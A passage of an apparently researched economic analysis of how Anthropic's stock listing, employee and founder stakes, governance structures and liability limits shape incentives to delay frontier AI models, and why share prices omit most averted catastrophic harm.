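Reported losses could also affect behaviour without any forced sales, if an investor pressed a developer to release a model sooner. Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, whose founders keep control through a special share. But they could still influence it, because they supply its computing power, and sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Lichtenberg. Both also sell models that compete with Claude, though, so a delay that reduced the value of their stakes might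 gain them some customers.

The defenders' argument also has a weakness here because it assumes that the market price is a reasonable measure of what has happened. If Amazon's quarter had ended on 25 November instead of two trading days later, on 30 November, its Anthropic shares would have been worth $46 billion less. That difference is larger than Amazon's operating income in any quarter of 2026 so far.

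## Employees, founders and the decision to delay

Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic but have no vote on whether it delays a model. The founders and managers who decide also own shares, as do most of their roughly 5,300 employees. Since the listing, they have been able to check the share price at any time, so if a delay lowers it, they can work out their loss the same day.

### Where people count from

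A reference point is the value from which someone counts gains and losses. For a shareholder, it might be the price she paid, the share's highest price so far or yesterday's close. The reference point matters because most people are loss-averse, meaning that a loss bothers them more than an equal gain pleases them. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) asked people to choose between gambles and estimated that they typically weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown and colleagues (2024) combined 607 estimates and put the average at about 2.

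Someone who bought Anthropic shares at $83 and saw them close at $106.45 has gained $23.45 a share. In the earlier example, a six-week delay cost $1.78 a share if rivals eroded the new model's advantage at 50% a year. That shrinks her gain to $21.67 if she counts from her purchase price, but if she counts from the last close, she has lost $1.78, which at a loss-aversion weight of 2.25 feels as bad as missing out on a gain of $4. If every shareholder counted from the last close, a delay that cost $24 billion would feel like one that cost $54 billion.

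Anthropic's staff had little reason to feel such losses before the listing. The prices they saw in the first half of 2026 came from two funding rounds and a share sale, and none was lower than the one before. A delay in March would at most have made the next increase smaller, and nobody would have known by how much.

Loss aversion can also favour delay. Delaying is like buying insurance, because the company accepts a fairly certain loss to reduce the chance of a much larger one. In the experiments in Kahneman and Tversky's *Prospect Theory* (1979), 92% of people preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000, although the gamble was worse on average. But 83% preferred a sure loss of 5 to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000. Managers may therefore accept a delay readily if they take a small risk of disaster seriously, but may prefer to gamble on a release if they think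 mainly about the money they are sure to lose.

### Checking the price every day

A loss-averse investor who checks prices often will see many losses. Suppose a share returns 10% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. It falls on about 49% of days but in only about 31% of years. Benartzi and Thaler (1995), in *Myopic Loss Aversion and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, used the combination of loss aversion and frequent checking to explain why investors held so many bonds when shares had earned far more over the long run. They calculated that a loss-averse investor would find shares and bonds about equally attractive if she judged her results roughly once a year.

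Gneezy and Potters (1997) tested the idea in *An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods*. In each of nine rounds, students received 200 cents and chose how much to bet. They had a two-thirds chance of losing the bet and a one-third chance of winning two and a half times the bet, so a 100-cent bet earned 17 cents on average. One group chose a bet and saw the result every round. The other chose bets for three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result. A single bet loses 67% of the time, but three equal bets together lose 30% of the time. The group that saw every result bet 50.5% of its money, and the other group bet 67.4%.

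The result does not hold everywhere. In *Does Aggregated Returns Disclosure Increase Portfolio Risk Taking?* (Beshears, Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2017), people invested in real mutual funds for a year, and those who saw their returns less often did not put more into shares. The effect also disappeared in simpler bets when people had to wait several days for the outcome. But a field experiment by Larson, List and Metcalfe (2016) found that professional traders invested 33% more in risky assets when they saw prices less often.

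These experiments make it plausible that a daily price increases the perceived cost of a delay, but they don't show by how much. None of them involved people deciding whether to delay a product.

*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares fell 8.5% on their second day of trading and another 1.4% on the third. By the following Wednesday they were 15% below their first close. An employee who checked the price only on 19 and 30 November would have seen a gain of 9.5%.

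### What staff own and when they can sell

Employees held about 1.8 billion options and 1.1 billion other share awards, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). An option lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price, which averaged $2.91. At the $83 offer price, the options and awards were worth about $236 billion after paying for the options. Each $1 change in the share price changes that value by $2.9 billion, so a fall of $1.78 would cost staff about $5.2 billion, or nearly $1 million each on average.

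*Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…* (Fore, 2026) puts the average stake at more than $40 million, but that figure is misleading because a few hundred early employees account for much of it. Cameron cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees have more than $10 million and 600 have more than $100 million. A typical stake is therefore probably closer to $10 million.

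The share price would have to fall 97% from $106.45 before the average option became worthless, so long-serving staff have almost no risk of a loss from a delay, measured against what they paid. But employees may judge their gains against a different price. Heath, Huddart and Lang (1999), in *Psychological Factors and Stock Option Exercise*, studied more than 50,000 employees at seven companies and found that they exercised options about twice as actively once the share price had passed its high for the previous year. If Anthropic's staff behave similarly, they may compare today's price with the record of $123.18, and even the millionaires among them could feel poorer after a delay.

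Most employees can't sell yet because lock-ups, which bar sales for up to 180 days, also cover staff. Many can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The founders have to wait up to 365 days, although they can sell a portion after about 180.

The restrictions on selling shares end in stages. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), directors, officers, and current and former staff other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. Various holders can sell 303 million more from 15 December, another 303 million from 5 January, 353 million from 19 January, and another 353 million from 2 February. About 1.7 billion more become available for sale shortly after the company reports its annual results.

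Some holders will have just become free to sell when Anthropic has to decide in January whether to extend its training delay. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2017), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, found that companies' research and capital spending grew more slowly in quarters when more of the chief executive's shares and options were due to vest, which usually frees the executive to sell. Amodei can't sell in January, so the finding doesn't apply directly to him. It is more relevant to other managers, and to what the founders might want when their restrictions end.

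US law also forbids insiders from trading on important information that the public doesn't have. If staff know about an undisclosed delay that would matter to investors, they can't sell their shares until the company announces it. That gives them a reason to want a quick announcement, or no delay.

### Hiring and keeping staff when the price falls

A lower share price causes more practical trouble with new recruits. Suppose Anthropic gives an engineer $1 million of shares, vesting over four years, and the price then falls 20%. Her package is now worth $800,000, while a rival can offer $1 million at current prices. Anthropic could give her more shares to make up the difference, but that would slightly dilute every other shareholder. New grants of the same dollar value would also require 25% more shares.

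*The Option to Quit* (Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep, 2018) found that fewer employees left after a company granted options to a broad group of staff. Most of the benefit was temporary, because departures rose again in the third year. Shares may therefore postpone resignations more than prevent them, and the date when a large group of employees can sell may matter more than a fall in price just before it.

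A listing can lead employees to leave even if the share price rises. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared companies that completed a listing with similar ones that withdrew theirs, often because the market had fallen. Skilled inventors were more likely to leave the newly listed companies, although those companies also hired new ones. An Anthropic researcher who can finally sell $10 million of shares could resign even if the company doesn't delay a model.

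Employees who keep their shares take a risk too. According to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*, shares in the chip company Cerebras fell sharply in the six months after its listing, which hurt employees who had kept theirs. Anthropic's employees may remember such cases when they think about a delay in early 2027.

But people also leave companies they consider reckless. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over concerns about its direction, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*. If many of Anthropic's researchers joined for similar reasons, the company could lose more staff by releasing a model they thought dangerous than it would from a fall in its share price.

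### Wealth promised to charity

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) puts their total holding at about $99 billion at the last private price. At the offer price, the pledged shares alone were worth $112 billion, which implies a total holding of $140 billion. In the $1.78 example, the founders lose about $3 billion on paper, $2.4 billion of it on shares they have pledged to give away.

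The pledge could make the founders care more about the price, because a founder who wants to fund malaria treatment or safety research may think of a lower price as money taken from those causes. The pledge is also not binding. Anthropic described the founders' promises in its prospectus as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, Canelakes reported.

The company has also put 846.8 million shares into a charitable fund, and about half the staff have joined a program in which the company gives up to three shares for each one they donate. Canelakes calculated that these two sources, excluding the founders' pledges, fell in value from $156 billion to $144 billion between the first day of trading and the following Monday. Readers saw a $12 billion drop, although no charity had lost a donation it had already received.

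Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the fund each time Anthropic's value rises 50% above a baseline, reportedly the $83 offer price. The first increase would come at about $124.50, only 1% above the record of 3 December. The extra 339 million shares or so would then be worth $42 billion. If a delay kept the price at $120, it would be wrong to say that the delay had cost charities $42 billion, because the price might pass $124.50 a month later and the shares would come at the other shareholders' expense.

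### Missing a quarter

Founders and staff worry about their own wealth, but managers of listed companies also have to explain each quarter's results to investors. For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed and interviewed more than 400 executives. About 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance, to meet an earnings target, and 55% said they would delay starting a new project, even at a small cost in long-term value. To keep earnings smooth, 78% would give up some long-term value, though most of them only a little.

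The executives were describing what they would do, which is weaker evidence than what they did. Applied to AI, their answers suggest that managers who want to improve this quarter's profit might welcome a training delay, because it postpones spending. They would dislike a release pause, which postpones income, and they might cut safety testing, which brings in no revenue by the end of the quarter. But Anthropic owes much of its computing bill whether or not it trains a model, so a training delay would save it less than the survey suggests.

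Later comparisons of listed and private companies conflict on whether listing makes managers short-sighted. Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2015), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, found that listed US companies invested much less than similar private ones and responded less to new opportunities. The gap was largest in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news. Feldman, Kawano, Patel and colleagues (2021), in *Investment Differences between Public and Private Firms*, used US tax returns and found that listed companies invested more, especially in research, and shifted their investment towards research after listing.

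The tax data cover spending on research that the earlier comparison largely missed, so they are probably the better guide to an AI company. But more research doesn't necessarily mean more caution, because a frontier company under pressure from shareholders could spend more on its next model while taking less time to check it.

### Cash and computing bills

A low share price matters most to a company that needs to sell shares. Anthropic (2026) announced that its offering had closed at 1.127 billion shares, which at $83 each comes to $93.5 billion, nearly all of it for the company. If a delay had lowered the offer price by 10%, the same shares would have raised $9.4 billion less, whereas a fall in the price after the sale would not have reduced the amount raised.

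A lower share price would affect a later sale less than one might expect. To raise $50 billion at $106.45 a share, Anthropic would have to issue about 470 million shares. At a price 10% lower, it would have to issue another 52 million, or 0.4% of the company. It also isn't short of money. Mowshowitz calculated in October that it had $131 billion on hand, so it probably had more than $200 billion after the offering.

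Anthropic's future bills are much larger. Mowshowitz put its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. By the 10 November version of the prospectus, its purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, had reached $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). At least $276.2 billion must go to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity, although it pays only as they deliver it (Sean, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, 2026).

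At that rate, six weeks cost about $8.1 billion. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it delays a model, and it can use idle chips to serve customers or run safety tests, so the sum isn't part of the cost of a delay. The commitments matter because the company needs income to meet them and its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. A manager may still find a delay hard to justify when the company has paid for a data centre it isn't using.

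### Who can delay a model at Anthropic

Anthropic makes decisions about risky models under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules it wrote for itself. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment, and the resulting plan to develop or release the model, is good enough. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), they need approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk other companies already create.

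The trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company. It holds a special share that pays nothing but carries the right to elect directors. The founders hold another special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Who | Power over a delay | Stake in the share price |
|---|---|---|
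| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Make the decision in most cases | Amodei shares in the founders' holding |
| Board | Can replace the chief executive and must approve some risk reports | Varies by director |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Must approve the same reports and elects directors | None through its special share |
| Founders | Hold 50.1% of general votes | About $140 billion at $83 a share |
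| Employees | Vote on a few matters through a special class of share | About $236 billion at $83 a share |
| Other shareholders | Vote, but can't outvote the founders | All of their investment |

Accounts of the trust's power over the board differ. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that the trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. According to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the trust elects only three by itself, and the other shareholders, led by the founders, elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of a board committee that the founders are likely to control.

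If Amodei wanted to release a model and the trust wanted to wait, the trust could refuse its approval only if the case for release rested on the argument about other companies. Otherwise it would have to persuade the board or replace directors, and it fully controls only three seats, one short of a majority. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trust "cannot determine the everyday decisions" of management. The founders and employees have the most personal wealth at stake, while the trust has none, and Mowshowitz says those two groups together can overrule it.

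Amodei can delay a model much more easily than anyone else can make him delay one. He did not need the trust's approval to put off training in November.

The board also has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan's industry is used to holding back products until tests are complete. The committee oversees safety, but the published rules don't make clear whether it can stop a release.

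### What directors owe, and to whom

Anthropic's directors must weigh shareholders' returns, the stated public benefit and the interests of people the company materially affects. Gadinis contrasted this with Twitter's 2022 sale to Elon Musk. Twitter was an ordinary corporation, and he thought its directors had to accept such a high offer even if they considered Musk the wrong owner. Directors with Anthropic's duties could have weighed the effect on users.

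Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, gives the company's directors a lot of freedom. A court will normally accept their decision if they informed themselves, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that no person of sound judgement would approve. Owning shares does not by itself count as a conflict when directors balance competing interests. They could therefore lawfully approve or refuse a six-week delay that cost $24 billion.

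The right to sue belongs to investors. The table covers the main claims that a delay, or a refusal to delay, might lead to.

| Complaint | Who may sue | Main hurdle |
|---|---|---|
| Directors failed to balance the three interests | Shareholders with 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million of shares if that is less | Courts defer to informed directors |
| Somebody broke the trust agreement | Outside shareholders with at least 10% of the relevant votes | They must hold them for a year and throughout the case |
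| The prospectus was misleading | People who bought shares from the offering | Damages depend on a fall below the $83 offer price |
| The company misled investors later | People who traded at the distorted price | They must prove that it did so knowingly or recklessly |

The first threshold, for bringing a claim about balancing, is about 19,000 shares, or about $2 million at $106.45 each. The second, ten percent of the ordinary voting shares, would cost about $82 billion. Sharma notes that the trustees, the company and the founders' holding company can also enforce the trust agreement, so outside shareholders mostly depend on them.

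A drop in the share price caused by a delay is not enough by itself for shareholders to win a lawsuit, especially if the company has warned investors that it may delay models, as Anthropic did in its prospectus. A suit can still use up managers' time and money, and lawyers often look for grounds to sue after a large drop. If the share price rises after a risky release, shareholders have no loss to sue over.

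The hospital patients in the earlier example can't sue directors for balancing badly unless they also own enough shares. Otherwise they would need another legal claim, such as that a defective product had harmed them, and they usually couldn't bring it until the harm had happened.

### How OpenAI differs

OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, but a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. The foundation can appoint and remove every director, Stokel-Walker reported. Under an agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Anthropic's trust has no such explicit power over every release. Because California is a party to the agreement, a public official has a basis for objecting if OpenAI ignores it.

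Normally, an internal group assesses the risks of a model, and Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision. The committee has to step in if it disagrees. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, though the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not.

The foundation has a financial interest that Anthropic's trust lacks. It owns 26% of OpenAI, worth about $220 billion at the $852 billion valuation that SAN reported. A 10% fall in that valuation would leave it with $22 billion less for charitable work. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that for directors with both roles "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) expected OpenAI to ask for changes to the 2025 agreements with the attorneys general if its structure made it hard to go public at a good price.

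OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023. He was back within four days, after heavy pressure from investors and threats to leave from more than 700 of about 770 employees. The employees had been expecting to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the firing put that sale in doubt. Loyalty to Altman and the board's failure to explain itself may have mattered more than money. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust had led to the firing, not a dispute over safety. Still, the board had the legal right to fire Altman but couldn't make the decision last, even though OpenAI had no quoted share price.

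### Could Anthropic afford a 90-day delay?

Sharma, who advises international bodies on AI standards, proposes a test for any AI company. The company should state who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers one and who can override it. It should have enough money to survive a delay, so before the board approves a launch, the finance chief should work out how a 90-day delay would affect cash, forecasts and pay. Managers who bypass a safeguard should face consequences.

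Anthropic is in a reasonably good financial position to delay a model. Ninety days of its purchase and lease obligations come to about $17 billion, or roughly 8% of its likely cash after the offering. It could pay them even if its revenue stopped, and delaying one new model wouldn't stop its revenue. Paying these obligations will be harder in later years, because the company expects to incur $451.6 billion of them by the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year.

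With c at 50%, the earlier formula puts the cost of a 90-day delay at about $49 billion, or $3.66 a share. Staff would lose more than $10 billion on paper. If rivals gained nothing, their loss would be less than a fifth of that. Anthropic could reduce the pressure by promising in advance to compensate newer employees for part of any such loss, at the expense of other shareholders.

The rules specify who decides, but not whose decision stands if management, the board and the trust disagree. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board on releases. Sharma also asks who ensures that management gets the required approvals before proceeding. The trust can try to replace directors afterwards, but the model may already be on sale by then.

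### Does a listing weaken safety commitments?

SAN suggested in June that analysts could consider Anthropic slow and "too safe" if OpenAI released a more powerful model first. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay she thinks the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly, and she expects competition from less restricted Chinese models to put pressure on Anthropic's safeguards.

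The founders' votes are a strong defence against this outside pressure. Anthropic created their special share to help insulate them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. No hostile bidder can buy control while they hold it, and a fund that dislikes a delay can do little except complain or sell. After most of the founders have left, the trust will have more influence, and directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so replacing the board will be slow.

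But this protects the founders' judgement, whatever it is. They have much of their money and reputation tied up in the company, and they rely on employees who have even more at stake as a group. Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and relying on the founders is a similar gamble. Mowshowitz expects the trust to act as a good governance body but not as an AI safety body, so it may not resist if the founders change their minds.

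Customers' trust also offers some protection, since some would leave after a serious security failure. SAN suggested that investors might pay more for a safer company, and Gadinis expects a listing to help outsiders judge how safe Anthropic is, because it will have to answer more questions in public. But customers can also leave for a better model, as some may have done in the third quarter, and they are unlikely to punish a company for risks that fall on other people.

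Anthropic announced a delay eleven days after listing, which counts against the claim that a listed company can't be cautious. But its shares rose 15.9% that day, so Amodei did not have to defend a fall in the share price. A harder case would be a delay in spring 2027 that pushed the price below $83 just as thousands of employees became free to sell their shares.

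## Why prices leave out most averted harm

Suppose a new model might cause a catastrophe costing $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world produces in a year, and a six-week delay cuts the chance by 1 in 10,000. The expected averted harm is $10 billion. If the catastrophe would also make a company the size of Anthropic worthless, its shareholders would lose $1.42 trillion, so the delay reduces their expected loss by about $0.14 billion, or one cent a share. But the delay costs them $4.1 billion, or 31 cents a share, even if rivals take none of the company's business. Shareholders would therefore do better without the delay, although the harm it averts is more than twice what it costs them.

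Nobody has measured the 1 in 10,000, so the table also shows probabilities ten times smaller and ten times larger.

| Cut in the chance of catastrophe | Expected averted harm | Shareholders' part, at most | Time cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 billion | $0.014 billion | $4.1 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | $0.14 billion | $4.1 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | $1.4 billion | $4.1 billion |

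In the top row, the delay costs more than the harm it averts. In the bottom row, it averts harm worth 24 times its cost, but shareholders still lose $2.7 billion overall. Shareholders break even at a probability of about 1 in 350 (the 0.29 percentage points calculated earlier), whereas the averted harm exceeds the time cost from about 1 in 24,000. Managers who cared only about the share price would refuse the delay at any probability between those two.

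### Harm to outsiders

Shareholders lose from harm to others only if it costs the company money. If criminals use a model to do $10 billion of damage to hospitals and courts make the developer pay a fifth of it, shareholders lose $2 billion. The hospitals and their patients bear the other $8 billion, and investors have no financial reason to subtract it from the share price.

Investors do seem to price some of the harm that ends up hurting companies themselves. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Renjie (2026) found that over two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, shares in companies with poor environmental, social and governance ratings did 4 percentage points worse than shares in companies with good ones, after allowing for how much each company could gain from AI. The social ratings accounted for most of the gap, particularly those for data privacy and security.

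Investors price other AI risks less clearly. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, used 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles to build four measures of news about AI risk, and tested whether shares that were more sensitive to each measure earned different returns. The result was robust only for misinformation, where the most sensitive shares earned about half a percent a month more than the least sensitive, after adjusting for other known influences on returns. The other three risks could still be large if newspaper coverage measures them badly or if they fall mostly on people other than shareholders.

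### The limit on shareholders' losses

If developers had to pay for all the harm they cause, their share prices would fully reflect the risk of a $10 billion accident, as long as investors saw that risk. Share prices would reflect much less of the risk of a catastrophe, because under limited liability, shareholders can lose the value of their shares but don't have to pay the company's remaining debts.

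| Harm | Part the company legally owes | Shareholders lose | Others bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | A fifth | $2 billion | $8 billion |
| $10 billion | All of it | $10 billion | Nothing |
| $100 trillion | A fifth | $1.42 trillion | $98.6 trillion |
| $100 trillion | All of it | $1.42 trillion | $98.6 trillion |

For the larger harm, shareholders lose the same amount whether the company owes a fifth of it or all of it. They also have no financial reason to pay for a precaution that would shrink a $100 trillion disaster to a $2 trillion one, since either would make their shares worthless.

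For most accidents, though, $1.42 trillion is a very high limit. BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico cost the company roughly $65 billion. Limited liability takes effect at much smaller losses for a developer worth $1 billion, which could go bankrupt after an accident that Anthropic would survive.

### No payout after extinction

A contract that pays $1 million if humanity dies out is worthless, because nobody would be alive to spend the money. For the same reason, an investor who correctly predicts extinction can't profit from ordinary shares when it happens.

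In standard finance theory, an asset's price today is the average of M × Y over all possible futures. Y is what the asset pays in a given future, and M is how much investors value an extra dollar in that future. M is zero after extinction, so the price ratio of two assets that pay out on the same date depends only on futures in which M is above zero, as *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) shows.

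Suppose a bond pays $100 in ten years, a share will be worth $150 on average by then, and interest rates are zero. If extinction is impossible, their prices today are $100 and $150. If there is a 10% chance of extinction within those ten years, the prices fall to $90 and $135. The share still costs one and a half times as much as the bond, so nobody can work out the 10% by comparing the two prices.

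The risk of a smaller disaster does affect relative prices. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) cites research on the Cuban Missile Crisis which found that share prices fell more for companies whose headquarters were more exposed to the missiles. Someone who owned shares in the less exposed companies could reasonably expect to survive and be relatively better off. No company is less exposed to extinction than another, so the risk of extinction doesn't affect relative prices in this way.

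*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a paper written largely by AI agents to Chen's specification, models people who buy AI shares as partial insurance against AI taking their income. With a 1% chance each year of a sudden leap in AI, AI shares in the model cost about twice as much as other shares per dollar of dividends. This premium shrinks if some of those leaps end in extinction, because the insurance would then pay nobody. But it also shrinks if a leap becomes less likely, so an outsider could not infer from a smaller premium that investors feared extinction more.

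### What interest rates can show

Extinction risk should still make all long-term assets cheaper compared with money today, which means higher interest rates. Chow and his co-authors start from a standard formula for the real interest rate, the rate after inflation:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here g is the growth rate of consumption, σ measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another, and ρ is their impatience, which includes the chance that they won't be alive to spend their savings. With ρ at 1%, g at 1% and σ at 1, the real rate is 2%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the real rate would rise to 31%. A 1% annual chance of extinction would add about one percentage point to ρ, and therefore to the real rate.

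Some evidence suggests that people save and invest less when they expect to die sooner. Chow and colleagues cite a study in Malawi, where people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both studies concern individuals' own deaths, so they support the link between expected lifespan and saving or investment but don't show how bond markets would react to a threat to everyone.

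In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in at least 20 years but still within the historical range. He took this to mean that investors don't expect an AI-driven transformation soon. In the forum post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish allowed that the market might instead be badly wrong. An investor who thinks so can bet on rates rising, and will make money if other investors become frightened while everyone is still alive.

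High interest rates would not show whether investors expected rapid growth or extinction, since both should raise rates. Both arguments may also fail. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If AI creates new goods that people badly want, they may save to buy them, and rates need not rise with growth. Chow and colleagues accept this, but say extinction risk would still raise rates.

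Caleb Maresca of New York University has one model in which AI lowers interest rates and another in which it raises them. In the first, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to nearly zero. In the second, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people race to build up wealth before AI arrives, which raises rates even if nobody fears extinction.

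Andrews and Farboodi studied bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and the falls were concentrated around releases that made forecasters expect faster AI progress. In a simple version of their theory, the average release could have lowered the annual chance that money becomes useless by about 0.098 percentage points. Money would be useless after extinction, but also in an economy so rich that nobody needs it.

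The effect is not good evidence that each new model made investors feel safer. Over 30 releases, it would add up to nearly three percentage points a year, which Andrews and Farboodi consider surprisingly large. The prices of ordinary and inflation-protected government bonds also moved relative to each other, which a change in extinction risk alone can't cause. Other possible explanations are that AI makes wealthy people richer, so they save more, or that it improves the US government's finances.

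Even if the interest-rate theory is right, it can't be used to measure the harm averted by a six-week delay, because the effect would be too small to distinguish from ordinary movements in yields. Cutting the chance of extinction over the next ten years by 1 in 10,000 would lower the ten-year real rate by about 0.001 percentage points. On 14 September, when investors were reacting to the call for a slowdown, the ten-year government bond yield changed by 20 times that amount, which was still a small move.

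### Disasters that do not happen

Prices can reflect averted harm even though nobody can observe a disaster that a delay prevented. Insurers can't point to the fire that a sprinkler system will prevent, but they charge less for a house with one because they have records of many fires in similar houses.

Frontier AI has no such record, and for small risks it never will. Suppose 1% of releases caused a disaster and a delay reduced this to 0.99%, or one fewer disaster per 10,000 releases. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 15 million delayed releases and 15 million releases without a delay. By comparison, an investor who is wrong about next quarter's revenue finds out within months.

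Estimates of what a delay achieves can differ enormously. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. Gan's example assumes a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI if development continues at full speed, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. In Gan's example, a developer that used all its computing power for safety research would halve the danger from later models every 2.9 months.

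At that rate, six weeks would cut the danger by 28% and lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 63%, ignoring any risk from existing models in the meantime. That 12-point reduction is about 1,200 times the 1 in 10,000 assumed above, and would easily justify the delay even for shareholders. The chance falls only to about 69% if the research is half as productive, and stays at 75% if it achieves nothing. Anthropic didn't promise to use all its computing power for safety research, so 28% is probably far too high for its delay even if Gan's other assumptions are right.

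### Putting a value on lives

Governments can value a reduction in risk without a market price. US agencies typically count $10 million for each death a safety rule prevents. At that value, the $100 trillion catastrophe equals ten million deaths. A catastrophe that killed everyone in the United States would cost about $3,400 trillion. Cutting its chance by 1 in 10,000 would be worth $340 billion, or $1,000 a person.

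Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses such values to calculate what share of national income, s, a country should spend on reducing the risk:

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

The risk is δ, and η is the percentage by which it falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of a person's remaining life, v, is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. With cautious values of 0.01 for η and 1% for δ, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so the country should spend a little under 1.8% of its income.

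Jones's main example has a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending one full year's national income would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the country should spend 15.8% of its income every year for a decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. When Jones varied the assumptions in 10 million simulations, the best amount averaged 8.1% of income. But in a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending hardly reduced it. The best amount in the main example would also be zero if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

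These results don't depend on placing any value on future generations. Shulman and Thornley also argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. Growiec and Prettner (2025) agree in *The Economics of p(doom)* that society spends too little on AI safety, but find their results "extremely sensitive" to how averse people are to risk. A more general reason for caution, from a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), is that economists' tools work best for small changes and familiar outcomes.

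People may also underspend on avoiding extinction because the threat is so great. According to *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), a greater threat weakens the incentive to invest in avoiding it, since people who doubt they have a future give it less weight.

Jones estimates what a whole society should pay to reduce the risk. Gilson (2026) reported Jones's minimum for the United States as more than $310 billion a year, but a company that delays a model can't charge anyone for its part in that reduction.

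### What users lose

Share prices also leave out some of the costs of a delay. People often value a service at more than they pay for it, and they lose the difference while they wait. If users of the next model gain $2 for every $1 that goes to shareholders, the model is worth $710 billion to them, and receiving it six weeks late costs them $8.1 billion at the same 10% discount rate. Adding the $4.1 billion time cost brings the total to $12.2 billion, which is more than the $10 billion of averted harm, so the delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of catastrophe by at least 1 in 8,200.

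If the model would have helped doctors prevent 1,000 deaths in those six weeks, the delay costs another $10 billion at $10 million a life. Counting lives lost in a catastrophe but ignoring these would be inconsistent. In earlier work, Jones found that if AI reduces mortality, relatively large risks can be worth taking. However, the $8.1 billion may be too high, because users keep the current models during a delay and can switch to a competitor's new one.

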